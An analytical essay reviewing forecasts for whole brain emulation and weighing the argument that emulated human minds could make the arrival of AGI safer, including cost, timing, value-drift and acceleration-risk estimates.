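The often-quoted date of 2064 comes from Sandberg's 2014 paper and not from the 2008 roadmap that he wrote with Bostrom. He assumed that emulation would arrive once someone could afford enough computing power, could scan a human brain in enough detail, and understood enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model. He could not predict any of these, so he wrote a program that picked random values for them and ran it 100,000 times. This is called a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run the program did the following:

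1. It picked the level of detail an emulation needs. Most picks fell near the level that includes ion channels and voltages, which the 2007 workshop had favoured. The level determined how much computing power the emulation needed.
2. It picked a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion, with small budgets as likely as large ones on a logarithmic scale.
3. It picked a curve for the growth of computing power per dollar, fitted to historical data, that eventually levels off. The hardware date was when the budget could first buy enough power.
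4. It picked a year between 2014 and 2044 for the start of serious research on scanning whole brains.
5. It added about 10 years for scanning, with a standard deviation of 10. For neuroscience it used a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg found this the hardest part to estimate.

The emulation arrived on the latest of the three dates:

T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

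For example, if research starts in 2025, scanning takes 12 years and neuroscience takes 35, then scanning is ready in 2037 and neuroscience in 2060. If computers are fast enough by 2052, the emulation arrives in 2060.

A quarter of the successful runs ended before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% ended before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all runs, computers never became powerful enough. The dates also assume that emulation is possible, and Sandberg did not estimate how likely that is.

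Sandberg warned that the model mostly combines his own guesses, and its results depend on the inputs. Earlier versions of the paper used different data on computing costs and gave a median date of 2059, with a 10% chance of emulation before 2040. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Robin Hanson objected to the model's assumption that the cost of computing would fall to a fixed minimum within decades and stay there. Sandberg's later version included an appendix without that limit. He concluded that the alternatives did not drastically change the results.

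Some of the 2014 guesses are now out of date. Computers large enough for the level of detail that Sandberg thought most likely may already exist, given estimates of 40,000 to 60,000 H100 chips. Removing the runs in which hardware came last would make the dates earlier, because those runs tended to end late. But 12 of the 30 years in which research might start have also passed. If industrial-scale research has still not begun, removing those years moves the average start from 2029 to 2035. The model also has no separate step for recording living brains. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of recordings the main obstacle, but the model includes it only as part of the neuroscience estimate, the one Sandberg trusted least.

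Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) asked whether emulating a human brain by 2063 was plausible. They named the development of tiny probes that could record data inside a living brain as one of the two most uncertain factors.

### What neuroscientists expect

The survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues is the best evidence of what people outside the emulation community think. Between August and October 2024 they wrote to researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory, and to people with abstracts in the programmes of a large computational neuroscience conference. They received 312 responses. The median respondent expected an emulation of the roundworm around 2045, the mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

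The survey's dates are much later than Schons's. The median neuroscientist expected a model of a worm with 300 neurons to take until 2045, whereas Schons thinks a model of a fly or a larval fish could be ready by 2033. The gap is about 30 years for a mouse and more than 75 for a human. His conservative estimates reduce the mouse gap to between 10 and 20 years, but still put the human model a generation or more before the survey's median.

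Part of the difference comes from the definition of an emulation. In the survey, an emulation's behaviour had to be indistinguishable from that of the original animal or person, while Schons gives a date for a generic model without any particular person's memories. By the survey's definition, a worm emulation would have to learn and respond as the original worm did, and no current model comes close to that.

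Respondents were also asked to suppose that someone had preserved and mapped an animal's brain but had recordings only from other members of its species. Their median probability that an emulation could then reproduce the animal's long-term memories was 40%, rising to 62% with recordings from the same animal. The increase supports the view that functional data matter, although the question was about what is possible in theory, not how hard it would be.

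The median dates may also hide disagreement. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely it was that a well-preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, the median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, with few in between.

Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others responded to the survey, although the researchers offered them $75 and $20 respectively. People with strong opinions about emulation may have been more likely to answer, and it is hard to say whether this would make the dates earlier or later. Zeleznikow-Johnston attended the 2024 Foresight workshop and joined its roadmap group, so the questions came from within the emulation community, though most respondents were outside it.

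### Money, probabilities and testing

Nearly all the estimates from the workshops and from Schons assume money that nobody has promised. Schons says his optimistic dates require generous funding and no major setbacks. Zanichelli and colleagues put worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year, and Schons's guide implies about $0.8 billion a year over the past decade. At those rates, a $1 billion mouse emulation would take between one and two years of all that funding, and a $20 billion human emulation would take 25 to 40 years of it. Governments do pay for projects of this size, such as the Human Genome Project and the James Webb telescope, which each cost around $10 billion by Schons's count, but they have not yet funded brain emulation on that scale.

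Only Sandberg gave a full probability distribution. Readers can't tell from phrases such as "within five years" and "the late 2040s" whether the speaker thinks success has a 10% or a 60% chance. This matters most for plans that depend on several conditions. Schons's mouse model needs a successful emulation of a smaller brain, near-automatic proofreading, a way to predict function from structure, and about a billion dollars. If each independently had a 70% chance of arriving in time, the chance of all four doing so would be 24%. At 90% each, it would be 66%. These percentages are illustrative, but a forecaster could ask experts for real ones.

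Several budgets also leave out testing. The comparison table from 2024 lists validation among the obstacles for lo-fi models but not for hi-fi ones. Schons's budget for a small brain has no separate item for testing. The modellers could set aside data from some of the 50 recorded animals as a test, but comparing the model's behaviour with a living fly's would need separate experiments. By contrast, the lo-fi mouse group of 2023 planned to compare its model with the actual mouse on new tasks, and to scan the mouse's brain afterwards.

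### The forecasts and progress by October 2026

Some of the forecast periods have now begun or are more than half over. The periods in the table are measured from the date each forecaster spoke or wrote.

| Forecast | Forecast period | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| McIntyre: human upload within 5 years | ends May 2028 | no validated emulation of any animal |
| Lo-fi group: non-mammal demonstration in 2–4 years | May 2026–May 2028 | networks trained on worm recordings predict activity about 20 seconds ahead |
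| Hi-fi group: mouse connectome in 2–5 years | May 2026–May 2029 | largest densely mapped block is about 0.2% of the brain |
| Comparison table: lo-fi mouse in 4 years | May 2028 | models cover pieces of the brain |
| Schons: faithful model of a small brain in 3–8 years | late 2028–late 2033 | two adult fly connectomes; a matched zebrafish dataset near completion |

McIntyre's forecast is almost certainly wrong. It would require someone to scan, trace and model a human brain in about 19 months, and nobody has yet done this for a mouse. The hi-fi group's forecast for a mouse connectome also looks likely to be wrong. The largest public programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, aims only to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033, four years after the group's latest date.

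The lo-fi groups could still meet their dates for a non-mammal, depending on what counts as a demonstration. The fly that Eon Systems presented in March 2026 does not qualify, because its brain model was based on a wiring map, not recordings.

Dates counted from when a project is funded are much less useful for judging when emulation will come, because they cannot be proved wrong until someone funds the project. Forecasters might object that the count should start with funding, which is fair for a budget estimate, since an unfunded project cannot finish on time.

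Past project costs provide a check on the estimates that does not depend on their start date. Schons reports that the MICrONS consortium spent $100 million on one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, most of it on the map. At $200–300 million, a whole mouse brain would cost $0.4–0.6 million per cubic millimetre, about 170 to 250 times less. The next projects, at around 10 cubic millimetres, will show how much of that reduction researchers can achieve. If their final cost is still tens of millions of dollars per cubic millimetre, a whole mouse brain will cost billions, and Schons's date for the mouse model will have to be later.

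## The argument about emulation and early AGI

Many people at the Foresight workshops cared about timelines because they hoped emulation could make the arrival of AGI safer. In the Foresight Institute's account of the 2023 workshop, Duettmann explained the reasoning in terms of differential technology development. If nobody can stop a dangerous technology, people can still work faster on technologies that protect against it, so that the protection comes first. Here the danger is AGI whose goals conflict with humanity's, and the protection is software that thinks like a person because it copies a person's brain.

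The argument has four premises:

1. An emulated person would have human values, and would therefore be safer than other AI.
2. AGI is not too close.
3. A concerted effort could make emulation arrive much sooner.
4. Speeding up emulation would not introduce other risks or ethical concerns.

Duettmann presented the last three as conditions for the strategy to work, and human values as the reason to try it. Few technologies could meet the fourth condition as she worded it, so a fairer test is whether the effort would remove more danger than it adds. The strategy also depends on emulations being cheap and fast enough to affect events, a condition she did not list.

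### Would an emulated person have human values?

Researchers call an AI system aligned if its goals match what people want. One difficulty is that nobody can write down human values completely enough for a machine to follow. Rao reports that Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford suggested at the 2024 workshop that emulation could avoid this problem, because a successful emulation should have the same values as the person it copies. The group planning the new roadmap described such emulations as "aligned by default".

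This holds only if the copy is accurate, including the rules by which its synapses change. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that antidepressants, tranquillisers, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all alter how people feel, learn or remember, through the molecular machinery that an emulation would have to approximate. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as the right person and then change, as someone might after years on a strong drug. The essay warns that a first upload could turn out "effectively drunk or insane".

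*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on LessWrong, argues that filling gaps with machine learning would make the problem worse. If researchers could not work out how a type of neuron changes over several hours, they might train an artificial substitute until the whole model performed well. The post argues that finding a substitute that works is much easier than finding one that works as the human brain does. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds, then become steadily less human as its artificial learning rules took effect. Lappalainen's model of fly vision illustrates the method's appeal, since his team set the unknown parameters by training the network on a task.

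Even a perfect copy of a person would have human faults. A commenter on the post noted that societies with great inequality have rarely treated their weaker members well, and that emulations able to enhance themselves could become far more powerful than everyone else. The LessWrong essay also questions whether a person would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances, and argues that researchers can inspect and test language models much more thoroughly than people. The point about inspection is weaker for emulations, because researchers could read every variable in an emulation and rerun it under different conditions, but they would still have far less experience testing emulations than language models.

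### How values could drift

Avramidou's talk was mainly about what would happen after the first emulations started work. She drew on evolutionary theory, in which traits spread if their carriers leave more copies. Emulations could copy themselves, so the same process could change the values of a population even if no individual's values changed.

For example, suppose a company starts with 1,000 copies of each of two emulated people. One is happy to be copied whenever there is work, and the number of her copies grows by 50% a year. The other has doubts about copying, and the number of his grows by 10%. After ten years there would be about 57,700 copies of her and 2,600 of him, so 96% of the population would share her attitude.

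Robin Hanson's 2023 talk described an economy where this would happen quickly. He expected most emulations to be copies of the most productive people, working long hours for subsistence wages. Avramidou thought people could shape the environment so that selection favoured emulations that cooperate with humans. That would require someone to set and enforce rules about copying before the population grew.

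The 2024 workshop's table of benefits and risks shows how the participants compared emulation with other neurotechnologies. The main entries are below.

| Pathway | Claimed benefit for AI safety | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi emulation | an accurate enough copy of a person shares human values | technical difficulty; may take too long; early versions will be incomplete; partial results may influence AGI development |
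| Lo-fi emulation | human-like AI that is easy to modify and may come sooner | too little data; unreliable in new situations; misuse; unclear whether it can suffer |
| Enhancing human intelligence | cleverer people have a better chance of solving alignment | they may also build unsafe AGI faster; concentration of power; value drift; mental illness |
| Prosocial AI | AI that is more inclined to help people | AI that understands feelings without sharing them; developers may not adopt it |

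The table lists value drift and concentration of power only under enhancement, although both would also apply to emulations that can copy or modify themselves. It therefore understates the risks of a successful hi-fi emulation and focuses on the difficulty of building one.

### How close AGI may be

Respondents to the 2023 poll tended to find an early AGI plausible, and two speakers had already adjusted their plans. David Dalrymple of Oxford asked what an uploading project would look like if AI left it only ten years. The Foresight Institute's summary of his talk describes the following plan:

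- image the brain with expansion microscopy, using fluorescent antibodies to show the receptors at each synapse;
- learn how structure relates to function by experimenting on slices of human brain and on organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells;
- train AI to fill in the model's parameters from images of dead tissue;
- automate the slicing and distribute the tissue to many imaging platforms working in parallel.

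Dalrymple rejected two alternatives, electron microscopy with stains for lipids and "neural dust", tiny implants that communicate by ultrasound. Like Schons's later proposal to train software on recorded and mapped tissue, his plan tackles the translation problem directly. But he acknowledged that tracing axons and moving data around a densely connected model were still difficult. Ten years from his talk is May 2033. About a third of that time has passed, and no laboratory has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

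Lisa Thiergart, then at the AI safety training programme SERI MATS, had cut her estimate for the emergence of "dangerous AI" from ten years to five, or May 2028. The summary does not define the term, and an AI system could be dangerous without matching people at most work. The workshop's 2024 table put hi-fi emulation 5 to 20 years away, between 2029 and 2044, with the caveat that it "may take longer than short AGI timelines".

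Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of AGI range from the late 2020s to the middle of the century, partly because they use different definitions of AGI. The forecasting site Metaculus (July 2026) lists two widely followed questions on AGI. The easier one requires a single program to pass a text-based Turing test and several other tests, including learning an old video game. The harder one requires a longer Turing test with determined questioners, strong results on knowledge and programming tests, and the ability to assemble a model car with a robot.

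The Forecasting Research Institute set a higher bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asking when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026) that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had given probabilities for an AI system that builds its own successor.

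| Forecast from 2026 | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, easier question | one program that passes the shorter set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | one system that passes the longer set, including robotics | October 2032 |
| LessWrong essay | AGI, without a definition | probably 2031–2036 |
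| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predictions) | better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | the same | median 2050 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed, so dates without this assumption would be later. But the institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

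Schons's optimistic date for a human model is the late 2040s, about the same as the institute's forecasts and later than all the others in the table. That date is for a generic model without anyone's memories, whereas the safety argument needs at least a working human character with stable values. Emulation would therefore probably arrive after AGI unless AGI takes until the second half of the century.

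Forecasts that AGI is decades away still deserve some weight. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that the chance of AGI taking more than 20 years, until the late 2040s or later, was below 50%, but not far below.

Lo-fi emulation might arrive sooner than hi-fi emulation, and the 2024 table lists it as feasible within shorter AGI timelines, but people have less reason to trust it. It only imitates recorded activity and behaviour, so it is less certain to have human values than a detailed copy. The hi-fi group judged its own approach safer.

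### What a concerted effort could change

Emulation is a small field, so new money could in principle make a large difference. According to the LessWrong essay, spending on emulation itself is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and a billion dollars would cover 10 to 50 years at that rate. But the author expects almost no useful result if AGI is less than five years away, because laboratories need years to hire and train people and cannot absorb that much money at once.

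The author also expects AI to overtake most of the work that people finish before AGI. This table gives the author's guesses about how much sooner after AGI emulation would arrive because of such work.

| AGI arrives in | Spending on emulation by then, without extra money | Time saved by the whole field | Time saved by an extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
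| 5 years | $250 million | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 months | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 months | 0.1 months |

The last column is the whole field's saving multiplied by the share of spending that the extra money would make up. The months in the third column are guesses, and all the results depend on them.

They look low if early work can shorten experiments that AI cannot speed up. For example, the essay allows 3 to 12 months after AGI for learning how neurons behave and change, largely because cultured neurons take one to three months to mature. If people solved this problem before AGI, emulation could arrive up to a year sooner. The author considers that unlikely because almost nobody is working on it and it may need near-AGI tools. Byrnes similarly argues for starting slow projects early. He would develop the methods now and aim for a basic human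 connectome by 2040 or 2050, so that alignment researchers could use it then.

*Digital people could make AI safer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that emulation has only a small chance of arriving before AI, but suggests that the same neuroscience could lead to better brain-computer interfaces much earlier than full emulation. That is an argument for neurotechnology in general, and someone who accepted it might fund the interfaces directly.

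### How long after AGI

Even if emulation does not arrive before AGI, it might follow soon after, with AI doing the research. The LessWrong essay assumes that AI would remove every delay except the physical ones, then adds up the time needed for the steps that must happen in order.

| Step | What takes the time | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons behave and change | growing neurons for at least two rounds of experiments | 3–12 months |
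| Test the method on a mouse | scanning the brain, building the model, comparing it with the animal, correcting mistakes | 2–4 months |
| Scan a human brain | preparing, imaging and reconstructing the tissue | 2–4 months |
| Total | | 7–20 months |

The body of the essay says the work would take at least about six months and could easily take more than twelve, while its summary says several years. The longer estimates seem more realistic.

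By the essay's figures, scanning a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years, so finishing in three months would require 64,000 fast light-sheet microscopes. Factories now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, and at that rate 64,000 would take more than a century. The author thinks the instruments are simple enough to manufacture quickly and that factories could build them while the neuron experiments were running. But nobody has yet combined the necessary speed and resolution in one microscope, and a design fault discovered after production had started would cause months of delay.

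The assumption that AI would remove every delay in design, analysis and planning is also generous. An AI system that did so would be closer to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, than to most definitions of AGI. A system that only met the Metaculus definitions would not remove many of those delays.

Superintelligent AI might find a better way to scan a brain. The author doubts it, because the scanner would have to resolve features about 15 nanometres across and extract petabytes of information from a volume of 1.2 litres. MRI signals become too weak at small scales, and no known method could get so much data out of a living brain without damaging it. These limits are good evidence against scanning a living person, but weaker evidence against faster methods for dead tissue, and the author admits spending little time on the alternatives.

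### Whether emulations could compete with AI

Jacob Cannell, then at the computing company Vast.ai, argued in 2023 that timing was only part of the problem. He saw two reasons to build emulations: to let a person live on, and to use the copies as workers. Emulated workers, he said, must cost no more than AGI, including the cost of preparing and imaging the brain and running the model. A company that needs work done will choose the cheaper system, though a person who hopes to survive death may pay any price.

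He also suggested using a few expensive uploads to help ensure that AGI behaved well before it took over the work. The cost of running them would then matter less, but the uploads would have to exist before the AGI they were meant to guide.

By the LessWrong essay's figures, an emulation running on 20,000 H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost $40,000 an hour. Running it at five times human speed would reduce this to $8,000 per hour of thought, still 40 times the hourly cost the essay assumes for a senior professional. An emulation that keeps all its synapses would probably need 40,000 to 60,000 chips and cost two to three times as much. By comparison, 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current leading AI model.

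Few emulations could run at once. The essay uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. If emulations received 1% of these chips and each needed 20,000, 20 could run in 2026 and 50 in 2027. If each needed 40,000 to 60,000, the 2027 figure would be 17 to 25. This is very different from Hanson's economy of cheap emulations running much faster than people. With so few emulations, value drift through mass copying would not be an early problem.

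Cheaper chips alone would not close the gap, because they would make AI cheaper too. A better reply is distillation, in which a small neural network learns to imitate a large one. One estimate quoted in the essay is that matching a brain's useful work takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, which about 15 H100s could supply. But learning how someone's beliefs and memories develop over a year might require running the full emulation for a year. Nobody knows whether the imitation would preserve the person's values, which are the reason for building it.

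Supporters can also reply that emulations do not need to be cheap if their job is one that only a human should do. The essay considers three such jobs:

- **Copies of trusted people** could supervise AI during a dangerous period. The author replies that living people with good AI tools could do this at far lower cost.
- **An improved emulation** could become a superintelligence with human values. This would work only if everyone else stopped improving ordinary AI, and greatly increasing a person's intelligence might change their values.
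- **A working specimen of human values** could help researchers align other AI. The author thinks that interviews, experiments and language models trained on human writing would provide most of this information sooner.

The first and third replies are persuasive when living people can do the same job. They are weaker if AI works so fast that human supervisors cannot keep up, but emulations limited to about five times human speed would soon fall behind too.

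The author therefore finds only one situation in which emulation could matter much to AI safety, a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI that lasts long enough for someone to build emulations. The essay estimates the value of spending $100 million before AGI by multiplying four guesses:

| Guess | Value |
|---|---|
| Emulations are useful for safety in principle | 10% |
| If so, governments agree on a moratorium | 10% |
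| The spending makes emulations ready just before the moratorium would have collapsed | 0.3% |
| Reduction in existential risk (human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) if they are ready | 10 percentage points |

The product is 0.0003 percentage points, or three chances in a million. The third guess is small because finishing nine days earlier helps only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those nine days. If emulation takes T months and the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the chance that saving Δ months makes the difference is about h × Δ × e^(−hT). The maximum is Δ/(eT), when h = 1/T. With Δ = 0.3 and T = 12, this is 0.9%, which the author reduces to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

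The result is therefore proportional to the time saved. If the money solved the neuron problem in advance and saved three months, the benefit would be ten times larger. Giving emulations a 50% chance of being useful would raise it another fivefold. The calculation is most useful for showing which assumptions a supporter would have to defend.

### Could the research make AI more dangerous?

Duettmann reported that past discussions had reached no consensus on whether the neuroscience behind emulation would advance AGI without making it safer. The 2023 participants thought emulations might help people supervise AI and give it better feedback, but that a deeper understanding of human thought might speed up AI first. Thiergart stressed the importance of keeping technical insights from emulation confidential.

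*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* contains the most developed version of this worry. Its author would welcome a true human emulation, and thinks that one might even protect humanity from unaligned AGI. The objection is to the research that would come before it:

1. Researchers will learn to reproduce parts of the brain, such as the learning rules of the cortex, long before they can reproduce all of it.
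2. Some of these partial emulations will contain what makes brains intelligent but not what makes people humane.
3. AI companies are better equipped than neuroscientists to scale up such parts, train them and turn them into products.
4. Most projects will stop partway, so the likely outcome is more capable AI and no emulation.

Two ways of avoiding the problem seem to fail. A secret project would have to keep a large number of scientists from leaking their many discoveries for many years. A project could leave out the learning rules and copy only the brain's fast electrical activity, but the author thinks the resulting model would be no more useful than a language model, because it could not learn or form new ideas.

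One of several objections from commenters was that AI companies are improving their systems quickly anyway, so discoveries from emulation would add little. The author replied that this undermines the reason for building emulations. If a brain has no abilities that AI lacks, a human emulation could not protect anyone, and if a brain does have such abilities, they could leak before the emulation is finished. The reply is strong against people who want emulations to outperform AI, but weaker against those who want emulations only for the values they would have.

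The same commenter doubted that copying neurons would reveal how intelligence works, since researchers can already see every activation in a language model but have no theory of why it works. The author thinks AI companies would not need a theory, because they could enlarge an emulated mouse cortex and train it further. Nobody has tested either claim, because nobody has a working emulation of any brain.

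Byrnes agreed that a project aiming at a true human emulation would be dangerous, but defended connectomics. He thinks the cortex uses one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers would like to discover and which small studies already investigate. Human drives such as compassion depend on a separate set of a few thousand small groups of neurons. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups each year, and a connectome would show which to study first. He expects this to help alignment much more than it helps AI companies. But a whole-brain map includes the cortex too, and according to the post, publishing it would make partial emulations easier to build.

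### How much faster would AI arrive?

The appendices of the LessWrong essay, most of which Claude wrote, estimate this risk in days. The estimate multiplies neuroscience's share of AI progress by the fraction of a year's relevant neuroscience funding that $100 million represents, then converts the result into days.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
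| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience funding | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AGI arrives earlier by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The first row is based mainly on history. In the appendix's assessment of 20 major AI innovations, neuroscience directly inspired two, the neural network itself and a type of network for recognising images, and had a weak connection with five others. According to the net-harm post, few ideas have moved from neuroscience to AI because neuroscientists have understood so little so far. If that is right, the record is a poor guide to what would happen after a breakthrough in neuroscience.

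The funding share is uncertain too. The calculation assumes that $1–2 billion a year goes to relevant neuroscience, but elsewhere the essay uses $0.5 billion. The lower figure would raise the central estimate to about two days.

A more serious weakness is that the method assumes a dollar spent on emulation is no more relevant to AI than the average dollar spent on brain research. Emulation projects would look for the rules by which neurons learn, the knowledge at issue in the net-harm argument. The essay supposes elsewhere that a major neuroscience discovery could advance AI by five years. An average advance of 0.8 days corresponds to about a 1 in 2,300 chance that the $100 million produces such a discovery. With a 1% chance, the average would be 18 days.

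The estimate is also for less money than the strategy would need. Schons expects a human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $20 billion would bring AGI forward by about five months at the central rate. A programme large enough to have a chance of beating AGI would therefore have a less trivial effect on AGI's arrival than a $100 million grant.

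The essay calls an acceleration of about a day negligible, but its estimate of the benefit is also tiny. If delaying AGI by a year would reduce existential risk by more than about 0.14 percentage points, then on the essay's central figures the $100 million does more harm by hastening AGI than good by hastening emulation. Many people who worry about AI would expect a larger reduction than that. The comparison depends on all the guesses behind both estimates, and it leaves out any medical or scientific benefit.

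### Ethical concerns

The 2023 participants also listed ethical problems: experiments on virtual animals, invasive procedures on people, uploads that go wrong, hackers who steal or alter an emulated mind, and mistreatment of conscious emulations. Robert Long, then at the Center for AI Safety, told the workshop that emulations were an easy case in thinking about AI welfare, because they would resemble humans so closely that there would be good reason to believe they are conscious and give them moral consideration.

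This conflicts with the plans to use emulations for safety. Copying a trusted person to supervise AI would create many people to do a job that none of the copies had separately agreed to. Distilling a person's long-term behaviour could mean making a copy live through years of experience to produce training data. The essay mentions the second problem but otherwise sets moral status aside.

Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics aside and argue for emulation mainly on scientific and medical grounds. An emulated fly or mouse would be useful for both science and medicine whether or not AGI came first. This case does not depend on human values or on a race with AI. The net-harm objection still applies, because a working model of how a mouse's cortex learns would be just as useful to an AI company even if a medical charity had paid for it.
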